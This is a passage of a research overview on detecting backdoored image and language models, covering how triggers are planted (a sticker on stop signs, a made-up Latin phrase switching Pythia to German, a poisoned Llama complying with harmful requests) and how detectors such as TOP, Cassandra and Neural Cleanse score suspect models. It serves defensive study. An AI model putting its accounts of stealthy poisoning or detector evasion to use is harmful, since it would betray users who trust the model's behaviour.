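# Detecting backdoored AI models from anomaly signals instead of recovering the trigger

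## Backdoors, tampering and what an inspector can see

A backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, phrase or condition, usually known only to whoever planted the backdoor. Without it, the model behaves normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding the first backdoor in a neural network in 2013. Anyone who gets a model from someone else has reason to check it for backdoors before relying on it. They can try to reconstruct the trigger, or they can look for indirect signs that the model differs from one without a backdoor. Researchers disagree about how reliable these signs are.

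### Two models that pass their tests

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to classify American road signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to copies of the stop signs in the training photographs and labelled those copies as speed limits. The trained model misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

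On ordinary photographs the same model averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A buyer who tests it on their own photographs will see nothing wrong, because none of them contains the yellow square. The buyer also can't detect the 0.7-point drop, because they have no honestly trained model to compare with. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since the backdoored model was 5.4 points less accurate on speed-limit signs but 2.3 points more accurate on warning signs.

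Language models can hide a backdoor just as well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They inserted the made-up Latin phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at a random point in text typical of the model's training data, then replaced the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a German translation. The full training run has 143,000 batches, but four batches of this altered text were enough to make the model switch from English to German at a high rate when the phrase appeared.

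They then gave one copy five poisoned batches, followed by 995 clean ones, and ran it on eight standard benchmarks. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it rose from 49.6% to 49.7%. Nothing in the scores would make anyone suspicious, although the backdoor was no longer at its strongest, because clean batches slowly weaken it.

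Backdoored models do sometimes score lower on ordinary tests, but a lower score is weak evidence of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all the test requests that did not. Its accuracy on an easy science quiz dropped from 95% to 75%, but the same fine-tuning without poison cut accuracy to 50%. The drop was a side effect of fine-tuning, which many people do for innocent reasons.

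### What counts as a backdoor

The target is the output the attacker wants, which is "speed limit" in one case and German text in the other. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that produce the target when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy measures behaviour without the trigger, and an attacker wants both numbers to be high. Papers define clean accuracy slightly differently. Gu and colleagues use accuracy on ordinary photographs. Souly and colleagues use the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model does not switch language, so a perfect score there is not evidence of general competence.

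Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an attacker with access to the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) can also edit them directly. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add a third route, changing the model's architecture, but set it aside because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence community's research agency paid teams to build backdoor detectors and tested the detectors on thousands of models. A model backdoored by any of these routes counts as tampered, because someone deliberately altered it to behave in a way its users do not know about.

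Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that someone has searched for to make a model err. An adversarial example needs no tampering with the model. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". In *Neural Cleanse*, an influential 2019 paper on finding backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the same change works across images. A trigger makes the model assign arbitrary images to the target label, while an adversarial change made for one image fails on others.

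Backdoors are hard to distinguish from natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that behave like backdoors though no one planted them. Researchers can find universal perturbations, single patterns that make a clean model misclassify many different images. If an inspector discovers that one small patch makes a model label most pictures "speed limit", the cause could be a backdoor or a natural vulnerability. The difference lies in how the weakness got there, and the inspector does not have that history. TrojAI's test team trained models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, partly to keep the two apart, but the confusion still affected results throughout the programme.

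### What the inspector has to work with

TrojAI assumed that an organisation gets its model from a vendor or a public repository, or builds on a model that someone else trained, and sees little or none of the training data. An inspector in this position has a finished model, perhaps with its weights, and a few clean inputs, but has no training data or trigger and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models based on the same premise, that detection is useful only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

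Published methods make different assumptions about what the inspector has and can do, which matters when comparing their results. Wang and colleagues assume the inspector has correctly labelled images and enough computing power to run searches. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only as an online service. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does not let the inspector run the suspect model, but supplies the original model it came from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original. These extra models are reference models, meaning models of known or presumed status that the inspector compares with the suspect.

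An inspector gets the most help from a set of models already labelled clean or tampered. TrojAI released 1,000 of them for its first image round in 2020. By the end of the program it sometimes released only two, one clean and one tampered, to test which detectors still worked. A detector trained on a thousand models made the same way as the ones it is tested on has an advantage that a real buyer is unlikely to have.

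Inspecting a whole model also differs from screening inputs while the model is in use. A screener checks each incoming input for a trigger. Souly and colleagues describe one approach, looking for highly improbable words, though real text also contains many of them. The screener can see the trigger when the attacker uses it, but an inspector has to decide before then whether the model is backdoored.

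This rules out some of the most striking findings about backdoored models as direct evidence. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German, and broke their internal activity into separate features. Those features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Microsoft found that backdoored models attend to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Both results describe what happens once the trigger is present. An inspector can use them to rank guesses at a trigger, as Microsoft's scanner does, but cannot see them just by looking at the model.

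### A score or a trigger

An anomaly signal is a score that tends to differ between tampered and clean models and can be computed without the trigger. *EntropyScan* (2026) scores models that handle both images and text by the entropy of their visual attention, roughly how evenly they spread attention across a picture. It detected backdoors best when their attack success rate was high. A score like this can catch backdoors whose triggers nobody would think to search for, but it doesn't give the inspector a trigger to test. A high score shows only that the model is unusual, and the inspector still has to argue that tampering is the reason.

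Trigger recovery, or trigger inversion, means searching the model for an input pattern that activates its backdoor. The inspector can test a candidate trigger by adding it to clean inputs and watching what the model does. Khilar planted a backdoor with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Trigger recovery ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens using only the model's weights. An auditor who has this part of the phrase can try the obvious completions. A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because the trigger may be of a kind that the search does not cover.

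Some methods fall between detecting an anomaly and recovering the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers scored 512 pieces of text that the model had produced. A question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The question would not have set off the backdoor, because it lacks the obsessive tone, but a human can use it to decide where to look next.

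### How detectors are scored

The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector flags as tampered. It depends on the threshold the inspector chooses, so researchers often also report AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random tampered model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two tampered models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs of a tampered and a clean model are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Flagging every model above 0.45 gives a false positive rate of 50%, and raising the threshold to 0.6 lowers it to zero. Both thresholds miss the tampered model that scored 0.4.

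Cross-entropy loss is calculated from the probability *p* that the detector assigns to each model being tampered with, so a good ranking alone doesn't guarantee a low loss. The loss is −ln *p* for a tampered model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one, averaged over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets −ln 0.5, or 0.693, which is the score for guessing. Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. For a clean model, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and an output of 1.0 gives an infinite loss.

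AUC and cross-entropy can give very different pictures of the same detector. A detector that assigns every tampered model a 0.45 probability of tampering and every clean model 0.40 ranks them perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Yet on an even mix of models its cross-entropy loss is about 0.655, barely better than the 0.693 from always guessing 0.5. TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure but later switched to AUC, after finding that teams were spending much of their time adjusting probabilities and clipping them to avoid the worst penalties. A loss near 0.693 in an early TrojAI result could therefore come from a detector that can't distinguish tampered models from clean ones, or from one that ranks them well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities.

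Both measures need a set of models whose status is known. An inspector with only one suspect model needs another way to decide what counts as unusual. For image classifiers, the standard method is to compare the model's classes with one another. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to it. A backdoor should act as a shortcut into its target class, so that class should need a much smaller change than the rest.

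The inspector decides what counts as "much smaller" using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Say a model has five classes and the changes have sizes 48, 50, 51, 52 and 12. The median is 50. The distances from it are 2, 0, 1, 2 and 38, and their median is 2. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The last class then scores 38/(1.4826 × 2), or about 12.8. The inspector flags a class only if its change is unusually small and its score is above a cutoff, usually 2, so it flags this one.

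Medians matter here because a large outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. If the inspector used the mean and standard deviation of the same five numbers, the last class would score 1.99 and fall below the cutoff.

The test assumes that most classes are untouched, so that the median describes normal ones. It can also be expected to raise more false alarms as the number of classes grows. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 2% of harmless classes would fall below the cutoff by chance. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues' test flagged the real target and 23 harmless classes.

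## Whether a backdoor makes a model vulnerable to other inputs

An inspector without the trigger can detect a backdoor only if it leaves some trace elsewhere in the model. One proposed trace is broad vulnerability, which means weakness against many adversarial inputs and not only those that contain the trigger. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. Training on a trigger teaches the model a shortcut to the target class.
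2. Inputs other than the exact trigger can activate the shortcut.
3. A search for adversarial perturbations will find it.
4. Clean models have no shortcut that is equally strong.

There is good evidence that the shortcut exists. Whether the other premises hold depends on the kind of backdoor, the kind of search, and how the clean models used for comparison were trained.

### Three kinds of vulnerability

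Researchers call a model "vulnerable" when a small change fools it on one input (single-input fragility), when the same change fools it on many inputs (shared weakness), or when its errors concentrate on one class. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a single target causes shared weakness and concentrated errors by design, since the same yellow square makes the model classify many different stop signs as speed limit signs. It doesn't necessarily increase single-input fragility.

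Imagine two classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and changing the photograph moves that point in some direction. Suppose that in both models the shortest move that causes an error has length 1 for every photograph. The models are then equally fragile on single inputs.

In model A, the direction of the shortest step varies from photograph to photograph as if drawn at random, while in model B it is the same for all of them. A step that works on one photograph therefore works on the others in model B. In model A it almost always fails on a second photograph, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The step typically takes the second photograph only 1/√3072, or about 0.018, of the way along its own weak direction, so it would have to be about 55 times as long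 to work. An inspector can tell the models apart by reusing steps across photographs, but not by measuring only the length of the shortest step.

A single perturbation can fool a model on every image and still spread the errors over many classes. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, describe "all-to-all" backdoors, in which one trigger moves every class to the next one, so class 0 becomes 1 and class 1 becomes 2. Errors can also concentrate on one class even when each image needs its own perturbation.

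### Inputs that activate the backdoor without the trigger

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut inside a model. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as class 0. They then recorded the 512 numbers that the model's last layer uses to choose a class, for pictures with and without the square. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gave them a direction. They then moved the numbers for 100 clean pictures along that direction, without changing the pictures themselves.

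The average probability of class 0 was about 7% for clean pictures, about 90% at 60% of the distance from a clean picture to a triggered one, and nearly 100% at the full distance. The white square affects the last layer only through the shift it causes in that layer's input. Any other change to the picture that causes a similar shift should therefore activate the backdoor too.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argue in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that anyone with access to a backdoored model can build a working trigger, so no backdoor is secret.

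Their method starts from the fact that a picture with a trigger is also an adversarial example, because the trigger is a limited change that causes an error. A search for adversarial examples might therefore find the backdoor. On an ordinary classifier, though, the search mostly produces noise that is meaningless to humans. Classifiers that resist adversarial examples are more useful, because people can usually recognise the changes that fool them.

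Sun and colleagues used denoised smoothing to make the suspect classifier more resistant to perturbations without retraining it. This method adds random noise to an image, cleans up the result with a separate denoising network and passes it to the classifier. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that this procedure would give most often over many random draws of noise. The researchers then searched for large perturbations that made the smoothed classifier err, without specifying a target class.

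For backdoored models, the perturbed images often contained dense patches of colour. A person picks one of these patches and either crops it or makes a plain square in one of its colours, then pastes the result onto other images. This requires the model and some test images, but not the original trigger or the training data.

Sun and colleagues attacked six backdoored classifiers, covering three ways of planting the backdoor, and their alternative trigger beat the original in all six, by 3.8 to 16.6 points. The largest gap was in a classifier with five classes, where the original trigger had an attack success rate of 72.6% and the best alternative reached 89.2%. Random crops from the same perturbed pictures worked only 8% to 20% of the time, so it mattered that a person chose the crop. They also attacked 20 models from each of TrojAI's first four rounds. Average success fell from 98.8% in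 the first round to 82.2% in the fourth, as the backdoors became more complex.

An alternative trigger can still closely resemble the original. When Sun and colleagues planted triggers in several colours, the patches in the perturbed pictures mostly had the trigger's colours. A model that responds to imitations of its trigger is vulnerable to more than the exact trigger, but it isn't necessarily vulnerable to adversarial inputs in general.

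A harder case was a black-and-white trigger in a model that separates pandas from aeroplanes. No clear patches appeared, and colour did not help because pandas are also black and white. Noisy crops that looked nothing like the trigger still succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger. This is better evidence that a backdoor makes a model vulnerable to other inputs, though it comes from one model.

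Abad and colleagues tested whether the shortcut remains after a defender disables the original trigger. They applied two published repair methods to backdoored models, cutting the trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%. They then searched for new perturbations that pushed each picture along the backdoor direction, and these succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures.

It is unclear how much of that success comes from the backdoor. The search fits a separate perturbation to each picture, and ordinary classifiers are often easy to fool that way. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the original trigger, which worked no better than chance. They did not run the targeted search on clean models, which would show how much the backdoor contributes.

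*A Tale of Evil Twins*, a 2019 paper, found that poisoning a model and perturbing its inputs make each other more effective as attacks. An attacker can combine the two to make a backdoor harder to detect.

### Whether a search finds the shortcut

A shortcut helps an inspector only if the search finds it. Mu and colleagues ran an untargeted search, which pushes each picture towards any wrong class, on ten backdoored models, each with a different target class. The models sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the trigger was a slight warping of the picture. Every model put more than 40% of the perturbed pictures in its target class. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put 11% in each, and a clean model's errors were spread almost evenly.

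They also proved a lower bound on how much of an adversarial perturbation points in the trigger's direction, for linear classifiers whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the picture. If the model separates its clean training examples by a wide margin, the part in the trigger's direction is at least about 0.38 of the perturbation's length. For a random perturbation in the example with 3,072 dimensions, it would typically be about 0.018. Deep networks aren't linear, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same for them, but it may explain the experiments.

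Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, extended this work and concluded that the connection appears whatever the type of backdoor. Abad and colleagues found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 models, where the backdoor's target class was among the least common results of an untargeted search. With a warping trigger, only 1.03% of perturbed pictures were classified as the target, although a search aimed at the target reached it 99.07% of the time. They explain that an untargeted search crosses the nearest boundary between classes, and that for most pictures the backdoor's region isn't the nearest.

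The two sets of models differ in ways that might matter. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on a larger collection of photographs, and their warping backdoor worked on only 60% of pictures. A weak backdoor might cause fewer other inputs to be misclassified as the target class. But their white-square backdoor worked on 97% of pictures and caused no excess of these errors either, so weakness can't be the whole explanation. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) still treats a concentration of errors in one class as a possible clue to the target, but evenly spread errors don't show that a model is free of backdoors.

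Better search methods make backdoored models easier to identify. Sun and colleagues asked 15 people who knew basic machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors to classify 50 TrojAI models as clean or backdoored. Each person first saw ten labelled examples. The five who used denoised smoothing were right 89% of the time, and the five who used ordinary adversarial examples were right 68% of the time. The last five, who had only maps of which parts of a clean picture influenced the model, were right 52% of the time, little better than chance.

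These models came from TrojAI's practice round, its easiest, and had patch triggers. The method does not directly apply to triggers that warp a picture, blend something into it or put a filter over it, and Sun and colleagues left filter triggers out of their TrojAI tests. The method also has no exact rule for choosing a patch. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own experience may have helped, which is partly why they ran the study with outsiders.

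For some backdoors, no practical search will work. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to plant backdoors in a large class of deep networks so that the weights are statistically almost indistinguishable from those of a network without a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the model maps to an unusually similar output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the backdoor can find such an input in polynomial time.

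These are not small changes that flip a label, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like a sticker on a stop sign. It still means that adversarial search does not always expose the weakness a backdoor creates.

### Whether clean models have equally strong shortcuts

In Sun and colleagues' study, participants who used denoised smoothing built triggers that worked 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% of the time on clean ones. The researchers also tried the method on clean ImageNet classifiers. They found no obvious patterns at the perturbation size that had exposed backdoors, so they tripled it, but the resulting patches still caused few errors.

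The tests on two clean TrojAI models did less to rule out a weakness. Both models classified more than half of the patched pictures correctly, but they could still have misclassified many. Looking for suspicious colours is also a weak attack on a clean model, because a person may not recognise the model's weak points.

Reese and colleagues attacked clean models more directly. They used traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI's Round 11, where the planted triggers were either polygons or filters over the whole picture. For each model they optimised patches to cause errors, and to cause the same error on different pictures. The patches came in three sizes and sat either on the sign or in a corner of the background. The smallest sign patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, similar to the planted polygons. The team ran each attack five times, each time with a randomly chosen class of sign for the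 patch to disguise.

Clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, though the backdoored ones were slightly harder on average. The main difference was that some small and medium sign patches had unusually high success rates only in backdoored models.

The team then examined the small sign patches that had worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent it to that trigger's target. Most of these patches also looked like the planted trigger. When the class had no trigger of its own, 18% of the patches still led to a planted trigger's target. After the team excluded every patch that shared a starting class or a target with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models had similar success rates for every type of patch.

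Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less severe than planted triggers, which almost always work. They also write in their conclusion that no small sign patch that shared a class with a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, but this contradicts their own account of the patches above 80%. They probably meant the patches that shared no class with a trigger.

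The Round 11 result is strong evidence that a backdoor doesn't weaken a model in unrelated ways. It is much weaker evidence against the shortcut argument, under which the extra weakness should lead to the target, because the team removed the patches that would show this. Removing them made sense, since the team wanted to know whether clean models have natural vulnerabilities that could pass for planted triggers, but an inspector looking for a backdoor would want to keep those patches.

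Even before the removal, the difference appeared in only a few patches, so averaging over all the attacks would have hidden it. Many attacks also had little chance of finding the backdoor. If a model has 30 classes and one trigger that works on a single class, five attacks on randomly chosen classes have a 16% chance of including that class. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, examined perturbed pictures and chose the most suspicious patches.

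The size of the patch matters too. Large background patches fooled both clean and backdoored models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. An attack that fools both can't be used to tell them apart. The content of the patch also mattered, since plain black patches and random noise in the same place had no effect.

Other work also suggests that clean and backdoored models differ only in degree. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is produced by optimisation. The same triggered images also caused a clean model to predict the target class, though less reliably.

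### How adversarial training changes the comparison

Many of the TrojAI models had also been through adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for perturbations that fool the model and teaches it to classify the perturbed pictures correctly. This makes a model less fragile on single inputs, but it doesn't always weaken backdoors.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make backdoors stronger. They put a small trigger on 5% of the training pictures, all of them correctly labeled pictures from the target class. This is a weak attack because the model can learn the class without the trigger. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet and from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10.

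Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely on features that small perturbations can't erase, such as a conspicuous trigger. This explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also helped a much subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small area. That trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

Single-input fragility can mislead an inspector, as the same ImageNet models show. Under adversarial attack, the ordinarily trained model classified 0.1% of pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 18.4%. An inspector who took fragility as a sign of tampering would suspect the ordinarily trained model, where the backdoor hardly worked, and trust the adversarially trained one, where it worked most of the time.

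The paper's reviewers thought "trade-off" was a confusing way to describe the finding. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested saying instead that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that appear consistently with one class.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the type and size of the perturbations. Small changes to pixel values reproduced the increase in backdoor success. Larger ones almost removed the backdoor, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to about 70%. Perturbations that move pixels worked better against patch triggers. They cut the success of a 3×3 checkerboard trigger from 100% to 3.0%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Moving pixels randomly, with about the same loss of accuracy, left the trigger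 working 45.0% of the time.

Triggers blended into the whole picture showed the reverse pattern. Small changes to pixel values cut the success of one such trigger from 98.5% to 4.6%, but moving pixels around did not work well. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also reports a case with no trade-off, where the backdoor worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

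Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against triggers that resemble the perturbations used in training, but it can leave other triggers intact or strengthen them. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes the literature as showing that robustness to certain types of adversarial attack may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

Adversarial training in Round 11 mostly guarded against small changes spread over the whole picture, while Reese and colleagues attacked with patches, which may help to explain the result. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for natural vulnerabilities in clean, adversarially trained ImageNet models. In models with mild adversarial training, small patches still worked more than 70% of the time. The success rate of another kind of natural vulnerability, based on the model's internal features, fell to 20%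 in one of the models.

If the Round 11 models were similar, the clean ones would have kept much of their weakness to patches, and comparing average success rates would reveal little. That is only a guess, because Reese and colleagues did not repeat the patch attacks on matching models without adversarial training. But it fits their finding that, in some rounds, the clean models that detectors often misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training.

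A model's tendency to be fooled on many pictures by the same perturbation looks like a more promising sign of a backdoor than how easily it is fooled on average. *TOP* (2021) found that a perturbation made for one picture fools the model on other pictures more often if the model is backdoored, and used this to detect backdoored models in TrojAI.

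## How broad vulnerability is measured in image classifiers

To use broad vulnerability as an anomaly signal, an inspector needs a numerical measure of it that differs between clean and backdoored models. Average fragility is a poor choice because adversarial training also changes it. Most researchers have measured properties closer to a trigger's effect, such as how often one perturbation works on several images, how large it has to be, or where in the image it falls.

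### Reusing one picture's perturbation on the others

The most direct of these methods is *TOP*, short for "transferability of perturbation". Its developers, Todd Huster and Emmanuel Ekwedike, assume that the inspector has the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures. The inspector then does the following:

1. For each picture, search for a small change that makes the model abandon its original answer, without aiming for any particular class.
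2. Add each of these perturbations to every picture in the set.
3. Count how often the model's answer changes, and how many of the changes lead to the same class.

The fool rate (FR) is the share of all combinations of picture and perturbation in which the answer changes:

FR = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(xᵢ + δⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of pictures, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for picture i, and δⱼ is the perturbation made for picture j. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The fool concentration (FC) counts only the changes that lead to one class, k, and uses whichever class gives the highest count:

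FC = maxₖ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(xᵢ + δⱼ) = k and f(xᵢ) ≠ k]

Huster and Ekwedike illustrate this by adding one perturbation to three pictures, which gives three combinations to average over. All three pictures change class, so the fool rate is 1. Two of them land in the same class, so the fool concentration is 2/3. The concentration cannot exceed the fool rate, and the two are equal only when every changed answer is the same.

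They expect both scores to be high for any trigger that is linearly separable from clean pictures. This means that there are weights W and a number b such that W·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, is almost always negative for a clean picture x and almost always positive for the same picture with the trigger. A network can easily learn such a sum in training. Adding a multiple of W to a picture raises the sum by the same amount whatever the picture shows, so one perturbation should push the sum above zero for any picture.

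A checkerboard patch and a faint watermark are both linearly separable triggers. Huster and Ekwedike designed two triggers that are not, to test whether the effect depends on linear separability. The "3-pixel flip" reflects each of three pixels around its average value, so if a pixel averages 100, a value of 130 becomes 70. No fixed pattern can do this, because the trigger darkens the pixel in some pictures and lightens it in others.

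The "CDF flip" trigger changes a single pixel by reversing its brightness rank among pictures of the same class. If the pixel is brighter than the same pixel in 90% of those pictures, the trigger makes it brighter than in only 10%. Within each class, the pixel then has the same distribution of values with the trigger as without it, so no threshold on its brightness can separate that class's triggered pictures from its clean ones.

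They checked this by planting all four triggers in logistic regression models, which can use only weighted sums. The models classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With the checkerboard or the watermark, accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 84% and the trigger worked every time. With the 3-pixel flip, clean accuracy fell to 67% and the trigger worked 66% of the time. With the CDF flip, clean accuracy fell to 77% and the trigger worked 20% of the time.

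Neural networks learned all four triggers reasonably well, and all four raised both scores:

| Trigger | Convolutional network: FR | FC | Fully connected network: FR | FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Checkerboard | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 3-pixel flip | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| CDF flip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

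In the convolutional network, the triggers that the argument doesn't cover gave the highest scores. Linear separability may be enough to make perturbations transferable, but it isn't necessary. The type of search could explain part of the pattern, because it concentrated each step on about 1% of the pixels. That suits a trigger that alters one or three pixels better than one spread over the whole picture.

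The table contains only two clean models, so its perfect separation of clean from backdoored models is weak evidence. In a larger test with 40 Fashion-MNIST models, half of them backdoored, fool concentration had an AUC of 0.962.

### From scores to a detector

The TrojAI models were harder because they varied much more. Rounds 2 and 3 used 22 network architectures and up to 25 classes, and the triggers were coloured polygons or photo filters. Perturbations that are too small fool no model and ones that are too large fool every model, so a size that separates clean from backdoored models in one architecture may be useless in another.

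Huster and Ekwedike therefore calculated the scores for many sizes and several types of perturbation. They combined the results with logistic regression, fitted to a quarter of the labelled models that TrojAI had released for training. A high score should always count as evidence of a backdoor, so they dropped any score that received a negative weight and refitted the rest until all the weights were positive. Fool concentration was a stronger signal than fool rate, and they used only concentration for the final results.

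The detector's AUC was 0.87 in Round 1, 0.85 in Round 2 and 0.83 in Round 3. It did better on polygons than on filters, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.79 in Round 3. Its cross-entropy loss was between 0.42 and 0.50, well below the 0.693 for guessing but above the programme's goal of 0.347.

The method needs few labelled models to rank others by how likely they are to be backdoored. With one clean and one backdoored example, the AUC was above 0.8 in all three rounds when the backdoored models had polygon triggers. The method needed more examples to estimate probabilities well, taking between 4 and 32 labelled models to bring the loss down to 0.5.

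In a more realistic test, the detector was fitted on one round and applied to another. Its AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 and averaged 0.76. In the same experiments, detectors fitted and tested on the same round had AUCs of 0.87, 0.78 and 0.76, lower than the main results for Rounds 2 and 3. Compared with these same-round detectors, the AUC on a new round was only about 0.04 lower on average, though some pairings did much worse.

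### The size of a universal perturbation

TOP makes perturbations for single pictures and checks whether they work on others. An inspector can also search directly for a universal perturbation and measure how large it has to be. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) defines "attack difficulty" as E/S, where E is the total change to the pixels and S is the share of pictures that the perturbation fools. A perturbation with a total change of 60 that fools 80% of pictures has a difficulty of 75. If a backdoor provides a shortcut, a smaller change should fool the same share of pictures, so the difficulty should be lower.

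Cassandra uses more than this number to recognise backdoored models. Its neural network, trained on labelled models, receives the whole universal perturbation, the 50-by-50-pixel window where the change is greatest, and the attack difficulty. It correctly classified 92.5% of the models in TrojAI's 200-model practice round and 92.0% of the 1,000 models in Round 1. Without attack difficulty, accuracy in the practice round was 85.0%, so the perturbation's appearance alone was quite informative.

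A detector trained this way should work best on the kinds of backdoor in its training set. In the Cassandra team's tests on handwritten digits, changing the trigger pattern reduced accuracy only slightly, and it stayed at 90% or more. Larger differences reduced accuracy much further. In *Attack To Defend*, Fares and Nandakumar tested Cassandra on traffic-sign classifiers. It classified about 99% of the models correctly when the backdoors used simple patches, but its accuracy on four subtler attacks was 50%, no better than guessing.

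*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for labelled models by comparing the suspect model's classes with one another. For each class, the search goes through a few hundred clean pictures and builds up a perturbation that moves pictures into that class. Whenever the perturbation fails on a picture, the search adds the smallest extra change that would make it succeed. The search stops when the perturbation works on 60% of the pictures.

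They then refine the result by splitting the perturbation into a pattern and a mask that controls where and how strongly the pattern appears. They adjust both so that the mask shrinks, the altered picture stays similar to the original and the model still gives the chosen class. A class that needs an unusually small perturbation is the suspected target. In one network with a patch backdoor, the target class needed a perturbation of size 4.49, while the other classes needed 53.76 on average.

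Xu and colleagues tested 240 models. In their conclusion, they report that the method detected 157 of 160 backdoored models, but their detailed results add up to 171 of 175, with no false alarms on the 65 clean models. Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues' class-by-class search, detected 148 of the same 175.

Most of that difference comes from one kind of attack, in which the trigger changes with the picture. Universal Soldier detected all 15 models backdoored this way, while Neural Cleanse detected none. The two methods detected the same number of the 45 backdoored models trained on larger photographs. Xu and colleagues think that a search starting from a random pattern can settle on a real feature of a class, such as an aeroplane's wings, while a universal perturbation is already close to the shortcut.

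Universal Soldier is designed for backdoors that send inputs from every class to a single target class. If each class had a different target, no class would necessarily stand out.

### Detection from output labels alone

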